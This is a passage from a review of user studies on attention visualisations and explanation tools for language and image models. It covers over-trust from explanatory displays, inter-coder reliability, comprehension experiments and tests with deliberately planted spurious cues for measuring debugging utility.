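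Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed that accurate information can also produce unjustified trust. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, they tested *trust junk*, explanatory material that makes a model look trustworthy without helping people assess it. Their model predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam, which American law graduates take to become lawyers, and that everyone else would pass. Its 93.7 percent accuracy sounds impressive, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8 percent accurate.

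The researchers randomly assigned 83 people to one of three versions of a display. The simplest showed a candidate's profile, the model's prediction and basic information about who developed the model. The second added accuracy statistics, and the third also had charts of the candidate's scores and the exam results of similar candidates. Each participant judged whether eight candidates would pass.

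People with the fullest version followed the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3 percent of the time, compared with 75.3 percent for the others. They also reported more trust than people with the simplest version. Ratings of racial fairness were lowest for the simplest version, but ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. Because the fullest version added several things at once, the experiment cannot show which of them were persuasive.

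Neither experiment tested attention displays, and the participants did not debug models for a living. Experience may not protect against over-trust, though, since Kaur and colleagues found it among data scientists. Readers had most difficulty noticing a missing step, and attention maps leave out the value vectors, so users may not realise that they lack information about what a head passes on. The results also suggest that a grid of 144 accurate heatmaps might increase users' confidence in a model even if none of the heads is related to its error. Developers of attention tools could test both possibilities.

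### Reliability of coding

Researchers often summarise comments by *coding* them, which means labelling each comment with the themes it mentions. They can then count the labels, but the counts depend on who does the labelling. Lincroft and colleagues describe this process in unusual detail for PatchLens. They asked 61 people who had used either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer what was most helpful, what was most confusing and what they would improve. The 183 answers averaged about 15 words each.

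One researcher drafted a list of codes from a tenth of the answers. Two researchers then coded 21 percent of the answers together and revised the list, which eventually had 23 codes. Finally, they coded all the answers independently and measured their agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two people label ten comments as "confused" or "not confused" and disagree on two, so the observed disagreement is 0.2. Of their 20 labels, 8 are "confused" and 12 are "not confused". The disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the 20 differ, which is 2 × 8/20 × 12/19, or about 0.505. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2 / 0.505, or about 0.60.

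Alpha can be low even when two people agree on most comments. If each labelled one of ten comments "confused", but chose different ones, they would still agree on the other eight. Their observed disagreement would be 0.20, slightly more than the 0.19 expected by chance, so alpha would be slightly below zero. This is reasonable, because they would never have agreed that anyone was confused.

Each PatchLens answer could have several codes, so the researchers used a version of alpha that gives partial credit when two sets of codes overlap. The result was 0.47, or 0.58 when they grouped similar codes into families. By a common rule of thumb, alpha should be at least 0.8, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions. The two researchers then settled the codes for 107 of the 183 answers by discussing their differences until they agreed. Discussion can correct oversights, but it does not show that two other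 people would have reached the same result.

Some codes were much more reliable than others. Lincroft and colleagues report the agreement between two people on each code as Cohen's kappa. It was 0.86 for comments about seeing what the model was doing, 0.21 for comments about unclear instructions, and 0.00 for comments that the tool became easier to understand with use. After discussion, the researchers assigned this last code to six PatchLens users (19 percent) and one Transformer Explainer user (3 percent). They note that kappa is unstable for rare codes, but these counts are still very weak evidence that difficulties with PatchLens were more often temporary. They present all such counts as descriptions of what people wrote and do not test them for statistical significance.

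### The case for qualitative work

One example is enough to show that something can happen. A newcomer to the vision transformer tool concluded that only three attention heads mattered, so the developers learned that their display allowed this mistake, though they could not tell how common it was. Open comments can also reveal problems nobody thought to look for, such as the fault with spaces in PatchLens. An experiment with a fixed set of questions could easily have missed both problems.

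Comments help to explain numerical results too. From the counts alone, Dell and colleagues could not have known whether participants were flattering the interviewer or really believed that her video looked better. Correll and colleagues found from written answers that none of the 83 participants had fully worked out how the model made its predictions, which their fairness ratings could not have revealed. In the experiment on moral judgements, some people may have considered a missing step too obvious to mention, and interviews would have been a simple way to find out.

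Qualitative work can also show experimenters what to measure. In the PatchLens study, 45 percent of Transformer Explainer users mentioned unfamiliar terms or missing background knowledge, compared with 9 percent of PatchLens users. PatchLens users more often had difficulty operating the interface, at 34 percent against 10 percent. Knowledge test scores were inconclusive and could not have revealed these differences. A later experiment could test separately whether people can operate each tool and whether they understand its vocabulary. If two interviewees mistake null attention for a sign that the first word is important, an experimenter can write a test question to measure how many users make the same mistake.

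### What to disclose

Readers can judge user feedback much better if a paper gives the following information:

- how many people took part, how the developers recruited them and whether any had helped design the tool
- who ran the sessions, and whether participants knew that this person had worked on the tool
- what the demonstration covered, including any patterns that the developers pointed out
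- the exact questions and tasks, and whether anyone had a faulty model to examine
- how many participants made each comment, including criticisms, and how the developers chose the quotations
- who coded the comments and how well they agreed before discussion
- which suspected faults the developers checked against the raw attention weights, and what they found
- which participants they excluded and why.

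Exclusions can matter even in a carefully planned study. Lincroft and colleagues removed six people from their analysis, four of whom had repeatedly changed their answers about their AI background until they passed the screening survey. Their paper lists every code with its definition and the agreement on it. Correll and colleagues put their survey, displays and coding procedure online, so other researchers can check their interpretation or repeat the study with an attention tool.

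## Experiments on whether people understand a model better

To test whether a display improves people's understanding of a model, researchers need a task they can score and a group that does it without the display. Few published experiments have done this with attention weights. Other experiments have tested similar displays, such as coloured words or heatmaps over an image, or compared whole teaching tools in which attention is only one part. Participants labelled texts, predicted whether a model would be right, answered questions about how language models work, or checked a model's answers.

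### How the experiments work

Researchers usually assign participants to conditions at random, so that any initial differences in ability or interest between groups are due to chance. Each person sees one condition in a *between-subjects* design and all of them in a *within-subjects* design. A within-subjects design removes differences between people from the comparison, but it lets participants carry knowledge from one condition to the next. For example, someone who has learned from a display that an attention head links pronouns to names will still know it after the display is removed.

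The comparison condition determines what an experiment can show. Comparing the display with no display shows whether it adds anything, and comparing it with random highlights shows whether it matters which words are highlighted. If both groups have a tool, the experiment can only show which tool works better, and both could be useless. Lincroft and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on interactive lessons in which scores on language models fell in every group, including one that had no lesson. Without that group, the researchers might have blamed the lessons for the drop.

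The most direct task is to ask participants to predict what the model will answer, or whether it will be right. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, a participant who always expects it to be right will score 80 percent without understanding the model. It is therefore better to report separate scores for the model's right and wrong answers, and the score on wrong answers matters most for debugging.

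Comprehension questions about how a model works are easier to write and mark, but a person may know what an attention head is and still not know why a model failed on a particular sentence.

### Labelling texts with highlighted words

Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol*, tested whether attention weights can pick out words that help people classify a text. Some participants sorted film reviews into positive and negative. Others sorted film descriptions into horror and comedy, or into action and drama. Each person labelled 100 texts in which the words had different shades of blue. For each text, one of four methods, chosen at random, determined the shades:

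- CLS-A averages the attention weights from a special token called CLS to each word, over all the heads in the last layer. The model, DistilBERT, bases its classification on this token.
- LIME makes many altered copies of the text, records how the model's answers change, and fits a simple formula that gives each word a weight.
- SHAP divides the credit for the prediction among the words.
- The random method gives each word an arbitrary shade.

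Attention weights cannot be negative, so for LIME and SHAP the researchers coloured only words that counted in favour of the predicted class. The table shows the average time per text and the share of correct labels.

| Task | CLS-A | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 10.52 s, 96.1% | 10.83 s, 96.4% | 10.74 s, 95.4% | 11.21 s, 95.2% |
| Horror or comedy | 9.13 s, 80.9% | 8.72 s, 79.1% | 8.74 s, 80.4% | 8.79 s, 79.9% |
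| Action or drama | 10.85 s, 85.9% | 11.25 s, 84.9% | 11.66 s, 80.0% | 12.28 s, 83.0% |

With CLS-A, people were 0.7 seconds faster than with random colours on the first task and 1.4 seconds faster on the third, but 0.3 seconds slower on the second. After Bhan and colleagues allowed for text length and other factors, people were significantly faster with all three methods than with random colours on the first and third tasks, and with none of them on the second. They conclude that CLS-A also improved accuracy significantly, but they report significance tests only for speed. Accuracy with CLS-A was 0.9, 1.0 and 2.9 percentage points higher than with random colours on the first, second and third tasks.

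Every text had coloured words, so the experiment cannot show whether the methods helped people or the random colours distracted them. The paper's description of the method gives 50, 25 and 25 participants for the three tasks, but its results give 100, 50 and 50.

A more basic limitation is that participants judged the texts and were never asked about the model. Faithful highlights for the imaginary review classifier would mark exclamation marks, which would probably slow participants down. A program that highlighted "wonderful" and "awful" in every review would speed them up without using the model at all. Labelling speed therefore measures whether highlights are plausible, which fits Bhan and colleagues' definition of a good explanation as one that agrees with human reasoning.

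They also used only texts that the model had classified correctly. On these texts, the correct label and the model's answer are the same, so the researchers couldn't tell a participant who understood the film from one who understood the model. With misclassified texts, they could have asked participants what the model had answered, and a correct reply would have been evidence that the participant understood the model.

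People also tended to respond faster when the model was more certain of its answer. Bhan and colleagues interpret this as a link between the model's certainty and the quality of the explanation. But some texts, such as a review that calls a film "terrible" three times, are easy for both people and models even without highlights.

### Predicting when a model will be right

Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, asked people to predict a model's success at visual question answering, in which the model answers a written question about an image. The study's attention maps covered only the image, so the results may not apply to displays of attention between words.

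The model had four transformer layers of 12 heads each. To make a map, the researchers averaged the attention weights on each part of the image over all the heads in the last layer. Participants saw an image and a question, judged whether the model would answer correctly, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The group that saw no map was right 57.18 percent of the time, compared with 56.87 percent for the group that saw attention maps. The maps made practically no difference, and both groups were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

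Ray and colleagues then investigated why the maps did not help. They measured how closely each attention map matched records of where people look when answering the same questions. The closer the match, the more often participants expected the model to be right. However, the average correlation was almost the same when the model was right (0.32) as when it was wrong (0.31). In one example, the question was what kind of truck the picture showed. The attention map correctly highlighted the truck, but the model answered "pickup" when it was a dump truck.

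To warn users of such cases, the researchers trained another network to predict when the model would fail. They used it to draw *error maps*, which highlight the parts of the image that contribute to a prediction of failure. Two further groups saw both error maps and improved attention maps, and their accuracy was 60.00 and 60.13 percent. The paper describes the improvement as 30 percent, but accuracy rose by only about three percentage points. Because both groups saw both kinds of map, it is not clear how much each kind contributed.

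The additional network predicted the model's success with about 70 percent accuracy, so participants would have done better if they had seen its prediction instead of interpreting its map. Ray and colleagues also describe how someone could use the network to cheat, by showing a neat map centred on the image whenever the network predicts success and a random map otherwise. Such maps scored very well on an automatic measure of helpfulness, although they would not show where the model attended. They resemble the heatmap that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, which helps people make decisions without being faithful.

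Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, also found no benefit, but their title is misleading for readers interested in transformers. They studied VGG-16, a bird classifier with a basic design from 2014 and no attention heads. They use "attention" to mean heatmaps from five methods, including LIME, that estimate which parts of an image mattered to the answer. They chose images because earlier studies had found such maps reasonably faithful there, so if the maps still failed to help, a lack of faithfulness would be a less likely reason.

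In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned 180 people from a university's psychology participant pool to nine groups. One group saw images with the model's predictions. Five also saw heatmaps, and three saw other kinds of explanation. These included TCAV, which estimates how much a concept such as stripes matters to a class, and counterfactual explanations, which show how the image would have to differ to change the model's answer.

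Afterwards, participants predicted whether the model would succeed on each test image. Akula and Zhu measured what share of the model's correct answers and what share of its errors participants predicted. If the model is right on 40 images and wrong on 10, someone who expects success on 30 of the 40 and failure on 4 of the 10 scores 75 percent on the first measure and 40 percent on the second. Someone who expects success on every image scores 100 and 0 percent.

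None of the heatmap groups differed significantly from the group without explanations, while the TCAV and counterfactual groups did significantly better than the heatmap groups. In this case, people's ratings of usefulness matched how much the explanations helped them. On a scale from 0 to 9, the heatmaps averaged only 1.5 to 2.1, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for the other explanations.

The paper gives no scores for the prediction task, so readers cannot tell how large the differences were. Splitting 180 people into nine groups leaves about 20 in each, too few to rule out a modest benefit from heatmaps. The results support the conclusion that several image heatmaps gave beginners little help, which is much narrower than the claim in the title.

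### Learning how language models work

Some experiments test what people know about language models in general, rather than whether they can make predictions about a particular model. *Transformer Explainer* reports a between-subjects study in which 90 people learned about transformers from the tool, a blog post or a video. The tool runs GPT-2 in the browser and shows how the model processes text, including its attention. Its users understood the concepts significantly better than the other two groups. The tool also has animation, step-by-step guidance and editable input, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the attention display.

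Lincroft and colleagues compared the revised version of PatchLens, which does not display attention, with Transformer Explainer. They recruited people with no formal background in AI through Prolific, a website for research participants, and randomly assigned each person to one of the two tools. After learning from it, participants filled in questionnaires and answered 13 multiple-choice questions on topics such as how a model produces text one token at a time. The analysis included the same 61 people whose written comments the researchers coded.

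| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of correct answers | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 people | 1 person |
| Extended one of the tool's example prompts | 18 people | 14 people |
| Median mental demand (0 to 10) | 7 | 8 |

PatchLens users answered 1.22 fewer questions correctly on average than Transformer Explainer users, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.78 to 0.34. The interval includes zero, so the experiment does not show that either tool taught people more. It also does not show that the tools were equally good, because the interval includes a lead of 2.78 questions for Transformer Explainer, more than a fifth of the test. To show that they were, the researchers would have had to decide in advance what difference was too small to matter,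 and the whole interval would have had to fall within that limit (between −1 and 1 if they had chosen one question). The interval does make it unlikely that PatchLens was ahead by more than about a third of a question.

The study was too small to settle the matter. Lincroft and colleagues calculate that it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 2.20 questions. The detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so an equally good chance of detecting 1.22 would require roughly

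61 × (2.20 / 1.22)² ≈ 198 people

Other features of the study make the result uncertain. One question used the term "weights", which appears in Transformer Explainer but not in the PatchLens lessons. Without that question, the gap was 0.91 questions out of 12. When the researchers put back six people they had excluded, the gap fell to 0.54 questions out of 13. Transformer Explainer users were also more interested in learning about AI from the start, and nobody took the test beforehand. Still, Transformer Explainer remained ahead in every version of the analysis.

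Participants' ratings of their own understanding were almost equal in the two groups, and slightly higher for PatchLens. Within each group, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher on the test, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52. But a developer who relied on the ratings alone would have had no sign that Transformer Explainer might be ahead. Fifteen people gave themselves the same rating on all nine topics.

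The groups differed most clearly in what they did. PatchLens users wrote 78 different prompts from scratch, while the other group wrote one. Many reused the form of a lesson example with their own content. One lesson shows that a model has no access to anything outside the prompt, and a participant tested this with "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday".

This matters for debugging because people who suspect a fault have to invent inputs that might reveal it. However, PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its lessons suggest that users try their own, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place. The result therefore shows that a tool's design can encourage experiments. It does not show whether those experiments helped PatchLens users understand the model better.

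*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a third study, which had no comparison condition. ELIA is a web application that shows three analyses of a language model, each with an explanation written by another model. One analysis is a heatmap of how much each input token influenced the output, calculated by methods other than attention. Eighteen computer science undergraduates used all three analyses and answered three multiple-choice questions about each.

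Novices got 95 percent of the questions right, intermediate users 98 percent and experts 100 percent. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the system reduced barriers for people with little experience. But with 18 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7, so experience could still be strongly related to score. The high scores may simply mean that the questions were easy. Measuring how much the system helped would have required a comparison group that answered the same questions without ELIA, or without its written explanations.

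The participants also often relied on the person running the session for context, which people using the tool alone could not do. They gave the heatmap a median of 3 out of 5 for ease of use, the lowest rating in the study, so evidently not every display was clear despite the high comprehension scores.

### Checking a model's answers

Highlights can also affect whether people notice a mistake. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) describes "Highlighted Chain of Thought", a way of prompting a language model to mark the key facts in a question and the places in its reasoning where it uses them. Software then displays the marked passages in matching colours. The result looks much like a text with attention highlights, but the marks do not represent attention weights because the model writes them as part of its answer.

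Nguyen and colleagues used 120 highlighted answers to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them wrong. They made a second version of each answer by removing the highlights, so the wording was the same in both conditions. They randomly assigned 63 students to see answers with or without highlights. Each student judged whether ten answers were correct, with up to two minutes for each.

| Measure | With highlights | Without highlights |
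|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.26 s | 62.38 s |
| Accuracy when the model was right | 84.48% | 78.82% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 54.83% | 72.21% |

Students with highlights were faster and accepted 6 percentage points more of the correct answers, but they also accepted 45 percent of the wrong ones, compared with 28 percent without highlights. Scores varied widely between students. If the groups were about equal in size, the 6-point increase for correct answers could easily be due to chance, but the 17-point increase for wrong answers probably is not.

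Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right more than half the time, so highlights could still improve accuracy overall. If *p* is the share of the model's answers that are correct, the two conditions give the same overall accuracy when

84.48*p* + 54.83(1 − *p*) = 78.82*p* + 72.21(1 − *p*), so *p* ≈ 0.75

For a model that is right 90 percent of the time, highlights would raise overall accuracy from about 78 to 82 percent. A person debugging the model would still be worse off, because that person is looking for the model's mistakes, which is where highlights did harm.

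The highlights may have made the reasoning look well supported. In an arithmetic problem, for example, the colours can show that the model used the right numbers, even though it added them instead of multiplying. Attention maps had a similar effect in the study by Ray and colleagues, where a map highlighting the relevant part of the image led people to expect a correct answer.

### Differences by task and user

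The table compares the two studies on how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It shows how often participants judged the model to be right when it was right and when it was wrong. Someone who trusts every answer would score 100 percent in both columns, so the difference would be zero.

| Display | When it was right | When it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image questions, no map | 64% | 51% | 13 points |
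| Image questions, attention map | 63% | 50% | 13 points |
| Image questions, most informative attention head and error map | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Image questions, map trained to resemble human attention and error map | 65% | 45% | 20 points |
| Written reasoning, no highlights | 79% | 28% | 51 points |
| Written reasoning, highlights | 84% | 45% | 39 points |

The differences are much larger for written reasoning because students could check the answer, while participants in the image study had to predict success without seeing one. Comparisons within each study are still informative. Attention maps did not change people's ability to spot errors, and highlights in the reasoning made it worse. Only the displays with error maps improved it, and those used a network trained specifically to predict failure.

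Highlights helped people most when they were labelling texts, but even then the gains were small and did not appear in every task. A reader deciding whether a film is a comedy can use a highlighted joke without caring how the model works. To predict a mistake by the model, the reader would need to know how it might misinterpret the joke, which the highlight does not show.

Learning tools had better results on tests of general knowledge about how models work, at least compared with a blog post or a video. None of these studies tested whether that knowledge helps people predict a model's errors. Someone could learn from Transformer Explainer what queries and keys are and still do no better on the image questions.

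The participants were also quite different from the intended users of BertViz or AttentionViz. Most were students or people without training in AI. Those in the CLS-A experiment worked for a data science consultancy, but sorting film reviews made little use of their expertise. Only Eidt and Feldhus compared scores by experience, and their questions were too easy to reveal much. Specialists might learn more from attention maps because they know, for example, that a large weight on the first token often means nothing. But they could also be overconfident, as Kaur and colleagues found with data scientists.

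An experiment could test whether an attention tool helps people understand a model by randomly giving language researchers either the tool or only the model's inputs and outputs. After studying the same examples, both groups would predict the model's answers to new sentences, including some that it gets wrong. The experimenters could also plant a fault in the model and ask both groups to find it.

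## Experiments with known faults in the model

When a user reports that an attention display has revealed a fault, an interviewer usually can't tell whether the user is right. The researchers in the T3-Vis case study, for example, had no independent record of the model's faults to confirm that job titles had misled the classifier. Experimenters can plant a fault in the model so that they know what is wrong. They can then count how many people find it and test whether a proposed repair works.

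### How to plant a fault

Experimenters usually contaminate the training data with a *decoy*, a misleading cue that appears with one particular answer. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) sets out what a good decoy for a text classifier requires. It proposes a benchmark and does not include a user study.

One demonstration uses BERT and a set of short film reviews. The researchers deleted every negative review containing the word "movie", so the word remained only in positive ones. A model trained on these reviews can learn to treat "movie" as praise. It will then be right for the wrong reason on similar data, and its overall accuracy will not reveal the fault.

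Two numbers describe how strong a decoy is:

coverage = texts with the decoy / all texts

productivity = texts with the decoy that have its most common label / texts with the decoy

Suppose 40 of 1,000 reviews contain "movie", and 30 of the 40 are positive. The word's coverage is 4 percent and its productivity is 0.75. When the experimenters delete the ten negative reviews that contain the word, its coverage falls to 30 / 990, or about 3 percent, and its productivity rises to 1. The word now predicts the label perfectly, so the model can learn to rely on it.

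A decoy should also look natural. Earlier researchers inserted the word "text" into positive sentences and "video" into negative ones, which produced sentences such as "the performances take text the movie to a higher level". People who read a few of these would notice the decoy without any tool. Deleting reviews avoids this problem because it leaves the remaining sentences unchanged.

The next step is to confirm that the model uses the planted cue, because it may have learned an easier rule instead. When Idahl and colleagues tested their model on ordinary reviews containing "movie", it got only 47.5 percent right, about the same as guessing. The model had therefore learned to use the cue, even though the cue affected fewer than 3.3 percent of the reviews.

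Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) use a more direct check for image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. One of their models estimates age from hand X-rays, and in its training data every X-ray of a child before puberty had a hospital tag. They add the tag to untagged X-rays that the model assigns to other age groups, and count how often its answer changes to "pre-puberty". If it changes for 90 of 100 X-rays, the *spurious score* is 0.90. They treat a model as faulty if its score is above 0.85, and as normal if it scores below 0.1 for every cue and class.

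Participants then work with the model. Idahl and colleagues distinguish four tasks that earlier experimenters had used:

| Participants' task | How experimenters score it |
|---|---|
| Say what a faulty model relies on and whether they trust it | Correct answers, compared with people who see only predictions |
| Choose between a faulty model and a sound one | How often they choose the sound one |
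| Mark irrelevant words or suggest other changes | Gain in the model's performance after the update |
| Find corrupted training examples | Share of examples found, and the gain from correcting them |

The result also depends on which texts participants see. Experimenters who show only texts with the decoy make the search much easier than it would be at work. If 3.3 percent of texts contain "movie" and a user opens 20 at random, the probability of seeing at least one of them is

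1 − (1 − 0.033)²⁰ ≈ 0.49

A user would probably need to see two or more such reviews before suspecting a pattern, but the probability of seeing that many is only about 0.14. An attention map could highlight "movie" in every such review and still not help most users. Idahl and colleagues call this the efficiency problem and suggest that tools summarise many explanations at once.

### Debugging utility

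With a planted fault, experimenters can measure the uplift that matters for debugging:

debugging utility = P(fixed with the tool) − P(fixed without it)

Here P is the probability that one of the intended users fixes the fault in the time allowed. The experimenters have to decide in advance what counts as fixed. For the film reviews, they might require 85 percent accuracy on reviews that contain "movie", with at most a small loss of accuracy on the others. They should also record whether each participant named the cue, since someone could repair the model by luck, perhaps by adding new training data, or find the cause but fail to remove it.

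The comparison group needs the same model, data and time as the group with the tool. It should also be free to use ordinary methods, such as counting which words go with which label. If only the group with the tool could see the training data, the experiment would partly measure the value of the data.

It also helps to give some participants a sound model, because someone who calls every model faulty will detect every planted fault. Otherwise, a tool could look useful just because it makes people more suspicious in general.

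Suppose the true rates are 70 percent with the tool and 50 percent without it, for a utility of 0.20. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5))² / 0.2² ≈ 93 people

The 0.6 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the 80 percent chance. With ten people in each group, seven might fix the fault with the tool and five without it. The estimate would again be 0.20, but its approximate 95 percent confidence interval would be

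0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 10) ≈ 0.20 ± 0.42

or −0.22 to 0.62. The tool might then be harmful or extremely helpful. An experiment of this size would detect a real difference of 0.20 only about one time in seven. With 93 people in each group, the same rates would give an interval from 0.06 to 0.34.

Few attention tools have had 186 qualified testers, and small expert sessions cannot make up the shortfall. Experimenters can get more data by giving each person several faulty models, but participants who have found one planted cue will look for another. Results from the same person also tend to be similar, so ten people testing five models each provide less information than 50 people testing one each.

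### The survey of explanation-based debugging

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, review 15 studies in which people used explanations to correct language-processing models. They count work as debugging only if it leads to a repair, and so leave out studies that merely reveal faults. They compare the studies on three dimensions:

- **Context:** the model's task, the type of model and the source of the fault.
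- **Workflow:** how people receive explanations, what feedback they give and how the developers use it to update the model.
- **Experimental setting:** whether the feedback comes from selected participants, crowd workers or a simulation.

The workflow alternates between collecting user feedback and retraining the model. In a 2016 experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, crowd workers saw LIME explanations of ten predictions by a topic classifier and marked words that should not have mattered. The researchers deleted these words from the training data and retrained the model. They repeated this process three times, and the classifier did better on new kinds of text after every round.

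Deleting words improves the training data. Developers can also adjust the model's parameters directly, if the model is simple enough, or change the training process so that the model has to follow the feedback. With any of these methods, a series of sensible corrections to single predictions may make the model worse overall, so developers need to test the whole model after each round of corrections.

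The survey also collects findings about the people who give feedback, some from outside language processing:

- **Understanding:** People understood rules and keywords more easily than similar training examples. Some could not see why the absence of a word would make a model more certain.
- **Willingness:** People dislike answering endless questions about labels. Once they see explanations, they want to say more, for example which words to add or ignore.
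- **Accuracy:** Their feedback tends to concentrate on the few features that surprise them most. They are poor at adjusting numerical weights.
- **Frustration:** The most frustrating condition was to see explanations without being able to respond. Very detailed displays could also overload people and make flaws harder to find.
- **Expectations:** Some participants expected the model to improve after a session even if they had given no feedback.

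The evidence on trust is mixed. Explanations of poor models lowered trust, as they should, but Smith-Renner and colleagues (2020) found that trust recovered when people could give feedback. Honeycutt and colleagues (2020) found that giving feedback reduced trust whether or not the model improved. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend relying on feedback from several people and letting them check it before it changes the model.

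In an attention display, a user who corrects the most surprising line may leave a less obvious fault uncorrected. A slider for each attention weight, as in NLIZE, also requires the kind of numerical judgement that people find difficult.

Three of the 15 studies in the survey's table planted wrong labels in the training data, and all three simulated the human feedback. None of the 15 used decoys. The studies with real people mostly relied on faults already in the data, or on training sets too small to produce a good model. Most researchers compared a model before and after debugging, or compared versions of their own system, so the survey could not determine which kind of explanation works best.

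### FIND: disabling faulty features

In *FIND*, one of the 15 studies, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) asked crowd workers to identify faulty parts of text classifiers, then disabled those parts and measured the result. They did not plant the faults, but they had independent test data that could show whether a repair worked.

Each classifier was a convolutional neural network, an older design than the transformer, with 30 learned features that respond to phrases of two to four words. FIND shows each feature as a word cloud, with phrases sized by how strongly they activate the feature. Ten workers looked at each cloud and chose the class it was relevant to. The researchers disabled a feature if the majority did not choose the class that the model used it for.

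The last layer normally multiplies each feature by a weight for each class and adds up the results. FIND inserts a switch:

score for a class = sum of (weight × switch × feature) + constant

Each feature has a switch, which is 1 when the feature is active and 0 when it is disabled. If a feature has a value of 3 and a weight of 0.2 for "nurse", it adds 0.6 to the score for "nurse" until someone disables it. The researchers then retrain only the last layer on the original data, so that the remaining features can compensate.

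The first experiment tested whether people could judge the features. The researchers trained classifiers on very few reviews, had workers rate the word clouds, and sorted the 30 features by rating into three groups of ten. For restaurant reviews, disabling the ten best-rated features made the model much worse, while disabling the ten worst-rated slightly improved it. For product reviews, disabling the ten worst-rated features made the model slightly less accurate. The ratings therefore reflected how useful the features were, though even poorly rated ones could contain some information.

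The main experiments covered gender bias and texts from a new source. Bias here is the sum of the differences between each gender's error rate and the overall rate, so 0 means equal error rates.

| Classifier | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse | Bias in false positives | 0.250 | 0.163 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Bias in false negatives | 0.338 | 0.149 |
| Christianity or atheism, original newsgroups | Macro-F1 | 0.853 | 0.828 |
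| Christianity or atheism, new web pages | Macro-F1 | 0.731 | 0.799 |

The newsgroup classifier had learned to associate atheism with the names of frequent posters, such as Keith and Schneider. These names helped it classify newsgroup posts but not text from other websites. Disabling about 14 of the 30 features slightly lowered accuracy on the original texts and raised it by more on the new ones, as a successful repair of this fault should.

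In a classifier of abusive language, disabling the features that workers rejected made the gender bias worse. Some features combined abuse with words for women, as in "these girls are terrible". Workers kept these features because such phrases are relevant to abuse, and disabling others may have made the model depend on them more. One annotator then disabled every feature that involved gender, 18 of 30 on average. This reduced nearly all the measures of bias but lowered macro-F1 by 4 percent on the original data.

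The workers may all have read those word clouds correctly. The repair went wrong because the question about relevance did not distinguish useful features from harmful ones that also carried useful information. Attention heads could pose the same problem, since one head may have several roles, like the line-width head in HeadVis.

FIND provides good evidence that a display can help people improve a model, but the experiments do not measure how useful the display is for debugging. No group tried to repair the same models without word clouds. In the bias experiments, the researchers told workers not to treat gender-related terms as evidence for a class, and the annotator had an explicit rule to remove them, so these participants were applying a diagnosis the researchers had already made. The newsgroup experiment is closer to a test of discovery, though its workers only had to judge relevance,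 not explain what was wrong.

### Planted faults in image models

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues found that a display can reveal a planted fault without leading people to reject the model. They trained a classifier on images of birds against a sky and dogs against a bamboo forest. It labelled 97 percent of empty backgrounds with the animal they had been paired with in training, so it had learned to use the background as a cue. Heatmaps of its predictions correctly highlighted the backgrounds.

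In a separate user study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw images, predictions and one of three kinds of heatmap, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. For the three kinds of heatmap, the median rating was 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on the background.

Most participants said that the faulty model's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. Counting only rejections would therefore have overstated how much the heatmaps helped participants detect the fault.

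### Evidence on attention displays

Of the 15 studies in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey, only Cho and colleagues (2019) used attention as the explanation. Their model answered questions about tables. People indicated where in the question and the table the model should focus, and the researchers used this feedback to train its attention weights. The survey lists the study's experimental setting as "not reported". Moving attention towards the places people expect could make the display more plausible without correcting the answers, so a test of this method has to include new questions.

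FIND did not test attention either. The smaller version of BERT has 768 features before its last layer, too many for people to inspect one by one, so Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest disabling attention heads instead. Inspecting its 144 heads would be less work, but researchers would still need a display that shows what each head does as clearly as a word cloud shows a phrase.

There is some reason to think attention could help find planted faults. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) found that a misleading cue in a text classifier can change the attention patterns of individual heads. Its method finds the relevant heads, then scores each word's contribution by combining their attention weights with the information they move. An ordinary attention map doesn't select the relevant heads or show the information they move, so a user might not see the cue in it even if the weights had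 changed.

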